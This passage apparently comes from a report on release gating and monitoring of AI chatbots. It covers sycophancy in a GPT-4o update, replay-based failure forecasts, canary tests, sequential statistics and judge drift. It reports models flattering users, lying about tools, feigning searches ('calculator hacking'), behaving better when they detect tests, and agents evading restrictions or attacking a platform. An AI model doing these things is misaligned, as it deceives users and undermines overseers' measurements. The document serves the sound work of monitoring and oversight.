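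The largest discrepancy concerns the version that OpenAI restored, which it described as an earlier one with "more balanced" behavior. The newspaper reports that this version, known as GG and released in late March, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, so OpenAI's statement isn't necessarily false, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that the problem had begun a month earlier.

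### What a threshold would have changed

A threshold on the measures OpenAI already used would have let HH through, because it had passed the safety tests, scored well offline and won the A/B tests. A written rule based on those measures might even have weakened the testers' objections, because HH would have met every agreed requirement.

A ceiling on sycophancy might have blocked the release. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. Sycophantic models flatter users often, so detecting the problem takes fewer replies than detecting the rarest harms. For example, if 10% of GG's replies and 20% of HH's had been sycophantic, grading about 200 replies from each would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

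The result would still have depended on where OpenAI set the ceiling. Requiring HH to be no worse than GG would have made an already sycophantic model the standard. An absolute limit strict enough to fail GG as well would have blocked HH, but OpenAI would then have had to explain why GG was still in use. It is also unclear how far HH would have exceeded any particular limit. OpenAI's August 2025 card gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better, but no score for HH.

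OpenAI could also have committed in advance to respect the testers' judgment. An objection from the team responsible for tone would then halt a release until someone had investigated it and answered it in writing. This rule would have stopped HH without any new measurement. It would also delay a good release whenever the team objected to a version that turned out to be fine, and neither account reports how often that happens. If the team objected to half of all releases, managers would soon treat the written answer as a formality.

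After the release, a threshold could have triggered a rollback a day or two sooner, but only if it had been based on a daily count of sycophantic replies or a sudden rise in complaints. Early data on ratings and usage might well have looked as favorable as the A/B tests, in which case it would not have triggered a rollback.

### OpenAI's promise to block launches

In its account of May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised that its safety review would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over behavior problems based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good."

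GPT-5, the first major release afterwards, partly bore this out. OpenAI scored its replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This time, OpenAI used the A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as user preference. But the main GPT-5 model also did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway, after reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

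Later releases followed a similar pattern. The table gives failure rates on OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, not in ordinary use.

| Release | What got worse | Previous model | New model | OpenAI's reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | 6.4% | 11.6% | No increase in online tests |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Sexual content | 6.0% | 14.3% | Separate safeguards in ChatGPT |
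| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | Extra protection for minors |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | Separate safeguards in ChatGPT |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, in simulated long conversations | 3.3% | 9.9% | No increase in online tests |

The figures for the first two models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and those for the third from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 Thinking after noticing that it did worse on self-harm prompts containing images.

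A significant decline on a self-harm test evidently does not block a launch by itself. This doesn't strictly break the promise, which was to consider behavior formally, not to block every version that did worse on some test. OpenAI also ran these tests without the separate safeguards that can stop a bad reply before it reaches the user.

The August 2026 release resembles the GPT-4o decision in one respect: OpenAI again relied on online tests despite a warning from elsewhere. The online evidence was better this time because it concerned undesirable replies about self-harm rather than users' preferences, but how reassuring it is depends on the size of the trial. OpenAI had earlier estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in bad replies to such messages, OpenAI would have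 needed about 1.5 million messages of all kinds on each version. ChatGPT could easily supply that many, but the card does not give the number used. In the card, OpenAI promises to investigate why the online and offline results disagree, as it had done for GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

According to the August card, a post-release update in June reduced GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate on the gore tests from 39.6% to 17.3%. The May card had given the original model's failure rate as 29.7%. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time and that readers should not generally compare scores from different cards. Under a fixed ceiling of 35%, the original model would have passed in May and failed in August. To use a ceiling on tests like these, a company would have to keep one version of the test unchanged or adjust the ceiling whenever it changed the test.

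System cards are also a biased record of whether OpenAI keeps its promise, because the company publishes them for models it releases. If it had rejected ten candidates for flattering users, there might be no card for any of them. The cards could still list the criteria for rejection, but those for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update give no maximum sycophancy score, and the August card has no section on sycophancy.

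After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. It also paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards. These steps are the clearest evidence that OpenAI now blocks models for their behavior. However, the alignment tests in the card mostly check whether an agent evades restrictions, misleads users about its work or takes harmful actions, and have little to do with whether a chatbot tells people what they want to hear.

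## Forecasting failure rates before release

A company can enforce a maximum failure rate before release only if it can estimate how often the new version will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's difficult tests cannot provide this estimate because the company chose the prompts for being hard. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that replays ordinary conversations with the new model.

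### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate model writes a new reply.
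4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet. A judge model then checks every reply for each kind on the list.
5. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. If 80 of 100,000 replies fail, the forecast is 0.08%.
6. After release, the same judge grades the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

Replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real traffic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the forecast failure rate would be too low.

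The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. The judge covered 20 kinds of failure but not sycophancy, so the results don't show whether a replay would have caught the GPT-4o update. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

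### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real failure rates. The team therefore couldn't have adjusted the April forecasts to fit the results, but it made them too late to inform the release.

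OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts, meaning that a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 alone give the same median. Some of them, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
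|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Lies about tools, such as inventing a search result, became three times as common, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly.

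OpenAI's main comparison is between the replay and its difficult tests. Where a failure rate changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult tests in 7 (54%). All 13 cases concern disallowed content such as hate or sexual material, and only four concern GPT-5.4. Three of the difficult tests' six misses were on extremism, where every model had scored 100%, so the tests predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay still looks better, but its lead shrinks to 9 correct out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

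A simpler alternative is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The table shows how many kinds of failure the replay predicted more accurately than each alternative did. The p-values come from tests of average accuracy, not of these counts.

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Better than assuming no change | Better than the difficult tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
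| April 20, after release | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The corrections fixed two mistakes that Williams and colleagues found after seeing the results, and both had favored their own method. They had registered their forecasts, so they could show exactly how much the corrections mattered. The March forecasts are the closest to what a release committee would have had, and they were not significantly better than either alternative.

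The replay still has some use, because a company that always assumed no change would never block a release. Where rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 cases. But the company only learns which rates have changed after the release.

### Calculator hacking and rare failures

GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team later found the behavior when it audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so a replay could have warned OpenAI before release. The team knew of no other significant new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT across these releases. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behavior.

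The replay was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If OpenAI had set a ceiling of 5 per 100,000, the forecast would have been well below it, but the model would have used up a 30-day error budget in just over four days.

The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. It had generated replies with different software than the service uses, a practice it has since changed. Without such differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

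Better software would not help with very rare failures. OpenAI says that the method, as tested, cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in 200,000 replies. For the most serious failures, a company still needs targeted tests and the larger samples discussed in "How much failure to allow".

### What a replay leaves out

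A replay ends after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have answered the candidate model. The replayed transcripts in *DelusionEval* have the same limitation. Suppose the old model told a user to talk to their sister before cutting her off, and the candidate tells them they are right to be angry. The judge can grade the candidate's reply, but the replay can't show whether the user would have sent the sister a cruel message. The old model also wrote the earlier replies, and the candidate might have led the conversation somewhere else.

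OpenAI simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. That is plausible for harassment, which a judge can see in one reply. The result is less reassuring for harms that build up over conversations, because the judge graded only the final reply.

People may also use a new model differently. Even with the same model, failure rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The team now thinks using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

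Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the company is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to generate the tools' responses. To keep these responses realistic, OpenAI gives the second model access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses, and read-only versions of network services.

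The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A replay of GPT-5.4 also produced misbehavior at rates similar to those in employees' real sessions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had a full copy of the code for these sessions, which it would often lack for customers' work.

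### What outsiders can do

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. For three GPT-5 models, failure rates forecast from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

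A single forecast can be much further off than the average one. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models with real rates and found that 95% were within a factor of about 11. A WildChat forecast of 0.08% would therefore be compatible with a real rate anywhere from 0.007% to 0.9%, which is far too wide a range to check a ceiling of 0.10%. The errors were much larger for agent-related failures because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, so they also provide little evidence about long conversations.

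Public data is more useful for comparing companies, because every model can answer the same messages. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers by how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found something wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this result does not rule out that bias.

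An outsider can run such a test before release only if the developer provides early access. Even then, only the developer can check the forecast against private traffic after release.

### Deciding on an uncertain forecast

Suppose a company sets a ceiling of 0.10% on one kind of failure, and a replay forecasts 0.08% for the new version. If the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, the true rate lies between about 0.05% and 0.12%. The burn rate would be between about 0.5 and 1.2, and at 1.2 a 30-day budget would run out in 25 days.

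The company should choose its rule before anyone sees the forecast, because people who want to launch will point to the 0.08% and people who are worried will point to the 0.12%.

| Rule | Highest forecast that passes | Forecast of 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| Block only if the whole range is above the ceiling | 0.15% | Release |
| Block if the forecast itself is above the ceiling | 0.10% | Release |
| Block if any of the range is above the ceiling | 0.067% | Block |

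For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that 0.092% of replies would contain disallowed sexual content, and the actual rate was 0.110%. Under a ceiling of 0.10%, only the strictest rule would have stopped the release.

Even that rule is weaker than it looks, because 1.5 is the median error, so about half of forecasts miss by more. For GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 forecasts did, and in all nine the true rate was higher than the forecast. Covering 18 of the 20 would have required allowing for true rates up to about 3.1 times the forecast. With that allowance, no forecast above 0.032% could pass, so a company whose current model failed 0.08% of the time would have to reject a version forecast to halve that rate.

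Replaying more conversations would hardly make the forecast more precise. With 200,000 replies, the sampling error on a forecast of 0.08% is only about 0.01 percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from the simulation.

A better remedy is to replay the old model as well. If the simulation makes both models look safer than they are, the ratio of their simulated failure rates may still be about right, and the company can multiply the old model's real failure rate by that ratio. When applied retrospectively to the paper's figures for nine kinds of disallowed content, this correction cuts the median forecast error for GPT-5.4 from 1.5 to about 1.25, but the forecast for extremism is still 3.5 times too low.

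OpenAI has since compared replays in this way for a real release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and that bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI released the model, explaining that the rate was low and that the model "meets our safety bar in this area". It did not give a number for the bar in that explanation, so readers cannot tell what forecast would have blocked the release.

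For most failures, a company could release the new version if the whole forecast range is below the ceiling and block it if the whole range is above. Otherwise, it could release the version to a small share of users first and measure the real rate in their conversations. For severe failures, it should treat an uncertain forecast as a reason to block.

The company also needs to record how far its forecasts missed, because the right allowance for error depends on those misses. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in 0.056% of replies, while warning that the method was experimental. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping the old grading procedure and running it once more on the released model's conversations.

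## Canary releases and tests that can be checked continuously

A canary release can answer questions that a forecast leaves open, but it protects other users only if a bad release is detected quickly. Quick detection is the fourth premise behind a behavioral error budget. In Google's example of a defect that broke 20% of web requests, a few dozen requests would have been enough to detect it. Behavioral failures are usually much rarer, and someone has to grade the replies to find them.

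### How many replies a canary needs

Suppose the old version fails in 0.1% of its replies and the new one in 0.2%. The company grades n replies from each and compares the two rates with an ordinary statistical test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The formula gives about 23,500 replies from each version.

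That number depends heavily on how common the failure is and how much worse it gets. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1% would take about 1,100 replies from each version, while detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 would take about 2.4 million from each.

The formula also assumes that graders are always right and that replies are independent. Replies to the same user usually aren't, because a user who talks about self-harm in one message will probably do so in the next. If the company grades m replies per user and the correlation between them is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table applies this factor to the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and shows the effect of a judge model that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies.

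| Method of grading | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Perfect grading, one reply per user | 23,500 |
| Perfect grading, 20 replies per user, correlation of 0.05 | 46,000 |
| Judge model alone, one reply per user | 222,000 |
| Judge model, with people checking every flag | 26,000 |

Having people check the roughly 600 flagged replies would take 20 hours at two minutes each, but it is worth doing because the company would then need only about an eighth of the sample.

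How long this takes depends on traffic. A service that sends a million replies a day and gives the new version to 5% of its users will collect 23,500 replies in about half a day. With the same 5% share, a service that sends 20,000 replies a day will need more than three weeks.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A team that suspects its canary of doing harm will want to check the results every hour and stop as soon as the difference becomes significant, rather than wait for the planned number of replies. But an ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm keeps the risk that low only if the team looks once. Each further look is another chance for random variation to cross the significance threshold, and because the team stops at the first crossing, it never sees the difference fade. Ten evenly spaced looks raise the risk to about 19%, a hundred raise it to about 37%, and the risk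 approaches 100% if the team keeps looking indefinitely.

Developers at Netflix were doing this, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022). To measure how often it caused false alarms, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canary tests in which the two versions were identical, and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 from each version. Two ordinary tests, each with a nominal false-alarm risk of 5%, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations. Their test, designed for continuous checking, raised none. They warn that false alarms make developers distrust canary tests and waste time looking for faults that don't exist.

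Drug trials often deal with the problem by scheduling a few checks of the data in advance and applying a stricter threshold at each one. This suits trials that last years, but a company with a live chatbot would rather be able to stop a release at any moment.

### A test built from bets

An anytime-valid test keeps the risk of a false alarm below the stated limit no matter how often the team checks the results. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. Lindon and Malek (2020) apply this idea to software errors in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* by asking which version the next error will come from.

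Suppose the canary group and a comparison group on the old version are the same size. If the two versions fail equally often, the next failure is equally likely to come from either. A gambler who suspects that the new version fails twice as often would expect it to produce two-thirds of all failures. The gambler starts with $1 and bets accordingly:

- A failure from the new version multiplies the money by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3.
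- A failure from the old version multiplies it by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.
- An acceptable reply leaves it unchanged.

If the versions are equally good, the average multiplier is ½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. If the new version is worse, the money tends to grow, and the amount measures the evidence against the new version. Statisticians call this running total an e-process. Its defining property is that its expected value never exceeds one when nothing is wrong (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, *E-valuator*, 2026).

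Here is how the evidence might develop in one canary:

| Failures so far | From the new version | From the old version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 2.22 |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 9.35 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 6.24 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 19.71 |
| 21 | 17 | 4 | 26.28 |

To limit the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the team raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20. In this run, that happens at the 21st failure.

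The rule is based on Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. Suppose the versions are equally good and the gambler plans to quit on reaching $20. Every bet is fair, so no plan for quitting can raise the expected final amount above the starting $1. If the chance of ever reaching $20 is P, the expected final amount is at least 20 × P dollars, so P is at most 5%. The same reasoning gives an alarm level of 1/α for any false-alarm risk α. This limit holds however many times the team looks, so the team can check after every reply.

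Continuous checking can require more replies than a single test. If the failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the alarm comes on average after about 55 failures, or some 18,000 replies from each version. Some runs take much longer, so for an 80% chance of an alarm the team should plan for roughly 26,000, compared with about 18,500 for an ordinary test done once and only for an increase. But the betting test stops much sooner when a release is much worse than expected. If the new version failed 1% of the time, the alarm would come after about 1,300 replies.

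The gambler had to guess how much worse the new version might be. Lindon and Malek avoid the guess by spreading the bet over every possible difference. In the run above, the simplest version of their test would have reached 15.9 after 21 failures, and would have raised the alarm at the next failure if that had also come from the new version. Their test also handles changing traffic. If people ask more dangerous questions at night, both versions fail more often, but the chance that the next failure comes from the new version stays the same.

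Failures that cluster in one conversation break the test because the bets are no longer fair. Ten bad replies from the new version to a single user would multiply the evidence by (4/3)¹⁰, or 17.8, almost enough for an alarm. For this reason, Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring should treat the whole interaction as its unit, not the single reply. In a canary, the simplest remedy is to bet only on each user's first failure and run a separate test on the number of users with several failures.

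### Netflix's tests and the trouble with averages

Netflix used anytime-valid tests on its own software, where one of the main measures is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. Someone with a fast connection hardly notices a small increase, but someone who already waits a long time may give up on the service. Two versions can have the same average delay even though one produces more very long waits, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution. Their test raises an alarm if the new version makes delays above any particular length more common.

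In one canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, with the risk of a false alarm set at 1%. The median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds, and the 75th-percentile delay by 51 to 635 milliseconds. In another canary, a bug prevented several devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

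The tails of the distribution matter for chatbots too. Suppose a judge model scores each reply for flattery from 0 to 10. A new version of the chatbot could keep the same average score by being slightly less flattering in most replies and extremely flattering in a few. A comparison of the full distributions could detect this change even though a test of the average would miss it.

Netflix's speed will be harder to copy. Its software automatically reports every delay and successful start, so the data arrive within seconds and nobody has to judge them. A chatbot company can detect crashes almost as quickly, and perhaps outright refusals with a standard wording, but it can't detect bad advice that quickly.

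If the two versions are equally good, a canary test that stops only for an alarm may run forever. Netflix's developers choose a tolerance beforehand, and the test also stops once it has shown with confidence that any difference is smaller than that. This general method needs too much data for rare failures. Its formula allows as much uncertainty for rare events as for common ones, so showing that two failure rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points would require about 34 million replies from each version. A test designed for counts would work better for these failures.

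### When the judge changes

A canary compares two versions at the same time, so if the judge model becomes stricter, the measured failure rates of both will usually rise. After a full release there is no comparison group, and the team watches a single failure rate over time. If the judge's errors stay fixed, they distort that rate consistently. But the judge is often another company's model, which can change without notice, so a rise in failures may mean only that the judge has become stricter.

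*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a product has become worse or the judge grading it has changed. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of replies, called anchors. The judge keeps rescoring these anchors while it grades new replies. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them shift relative to the human labels, the judge must have changed. One betting test monitors the anchors and another monitors the new replies. If only the second raises an alarm, the rule attributes the change to the product. If both do, it attributes the change to the judge, unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of replies after the other one.

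Li tried this on simulated streams of 1,200 replies from two public datasets, with a change after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors for every five new replies. In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The anchor test detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and in 50 of 60 on the second, typically after 500 to 550 replies. In another experiment, Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which made a healthy product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 replies, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

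Li describes the usual industry practice as a rolling test, which compares the latest scores with the baseline after each new observation. On streams where nothing changed, the rolling test raised false alarms 75% of the time with the first dataset and 67% with the second, compared with 3% for the betting test. On streams from the first dataset that did change, 16 of the rolling test's 60 alarms came before the change.

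The anchors do have to be numerous and rescored often. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 replies, the monitor of new replies raised its alarm long before the monitor of the anchors did. When Li simulated a harsher judge under these conditions, the rule wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 58 of 60 on the second. In those runs, a company following the rule would have rolled back a model that had nothing wrong with it.

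The experiments also show that an average over all topics can hide a failure. Li simulated a mild drop in quality that affected only one topic, such as creative writing. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it at any of the three sampling rates. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it, but they need more evidence to raise an alarm. Six topics and five quality scores make 30 tests, so Li raised the alarm level for each test from 10 to 300 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%. At that level, the main setup caught only 41 of 60 regressions on the first dataset.

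Li's method has some gaps. The anchor test pools its topics, so it could miss a change in the judge's standards that affects only medical questions. If the product and the judge get worse together, the company following the rule attributes the problem to the judge and has to recalibrate before it can learn anything about the product. The human labels may also become outdated as standards change.

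Other recent work uses similar tests within a single task or conversation. Sadhuka and colleagues monitor a verifier's scores for each step of an AI agent's work and stop the agent when the scores suggest it will fail. On one dataset, this preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the computation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares that method with a much simpler one, which raises an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below a fixed level set using labeled examples. The simpler method caught about as many bad outputs and caught them earlier.

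The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a classifier trained for the task, but missed more than a fifth of the harmful conversations in another with a general-purpose safety classifier. Unlike a canary release, such monitors can interrupt a dangerous reply before the user has read all of it. But they score one output at a time, and a company cannot use them to determine whether its new version fails more often than the old one.

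### How real faults escaped at Anthropic

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces all three to the systems that run the models. The faults affected quality more than behavior, but they are a good test of the fourth premise because Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups, and the first fault still lasted a month.

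The problem began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again. Some people therefore had a run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong.

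Anthropic did not publish the failure rate on the misconfigured servers, but a hypothetical rate shows why the fault was hard to detect. Suppose 5% of replies are normally poor and a misconfigured server doubles that to 10%. The table shows what it would take to have the same 80% chance of detecting the fault as before, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Comparison | Poor replies | Graded replies needed in each group |
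|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 5% against 5.04% | 4.7 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 5% against 5.8% | 12,500 |
| Misrouted requests against the rest | 5% against 10% | 430 |

The last comparison is easy, but nobody knew that there was a reason to make it.

The other two faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The other sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. The three faults affected different hardware at different rates, which produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

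Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow response. Its evaluations were noisy, and they missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. It also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes, and it did not immediately link a jump in complaints on August 29 to a traffic change it had made that day. Detailed reports from users helped isolate the faults, according to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

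A canary test for new models would not have helped much with the routing fault. If a faulty server handles requests for both the old and new versions, both get worse and the comparison shows no difference. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that users reach, and to improve those evaluations so that they distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably.

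InfoQ also quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected to the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks that a piece of code gives the right answer) and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations. Simple checks are better where they are possible. Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so software can look for them in every reply without a judge model. Anthropic has added such a check to its release process, but there is no equivalent for flattery.

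### What a canary misses

A canary can show only the harm that happens while it is running. One of the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. From then on, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A 30-minute canary would have missed this fault. Anthropic has since promised that any change that might make the model less capable will get a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of limited use before wider release.

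Running a change for a few days before wider release would catch a fault like that one, but not harms that take weeks to develop. Checking after every observation doesn't help with those harms, because there are no observations of them yet.

Canaries also work badly for small groups of users. Suppose a new version doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only for the 1% of users who have an eating disorder. The company still needs about 23,500 graded replies from that group on each version, which would take a random sample of 2.35 million replies per version. Sampling the group more heavily would require far fewer replies, but the company would have to know who belongs to it. Lindon and colleagues have a milder form of this problem with rarely used devices, whose tests take longer. They add that viewing habits may change during a long test, which violates one of its assumptions.

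Faster testing also does not help when users like the faulty behavior. An anytime-valid test of ratings or return visits would only have confirmed sooner that people preferred the GPT-4o update. The company can catch flattery only by grading the canary's replies for it.

So the fourth premise holds for a large rise in a fairly common failure that a grader can recognize in one reply. A company with heavy traffic could detect that within hours. The premise fails for slow harms, and it holds for rare ones only if the company can collect and grade a very large number of replies.

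### Automatic triggers and alarms that call a person

When a test raises an alarm, software can withdraw the new version automatically or alert a person to decide. Netflix's system could stop a canary test automatically and alerted the developers when it found a fault.

Waiting for a person to respond does much less harm during a canary than after a full release. Suppose a service sends 10 million replies a day, and the new version fails 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the old one. A 12-hour wait leads to about 50 extra bad replies if the canary handles 1% of traffic, and about 5,000 after a full release.

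Automatic withdrawal is better suited to canaries, while a person should usually take a quick look before a full rollback, because a mistaken withdrawal does much more harm after a full release. Ending a canary by mistake moves 1% of users back to the version that everyone else is already using. Rolling back a full release by mistake disrupts every user and may undo safety improvements. A rollback is also the wrong remedy if the judge or a server has changed instead of the model.

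The betting test makes the two easy to combine, because higher levels of evidence correspond to lower risks of a false alarm. The table uses the earlier example, in which the new version fails 0.2% of the time and the old one 0.1%.

| Evidence | Highest risk of a false alarm | Average number of failures to reach it | Replies from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 55 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 84 | 28,000 |
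| 1,000 | 0.1% | 124 | 41,000 |

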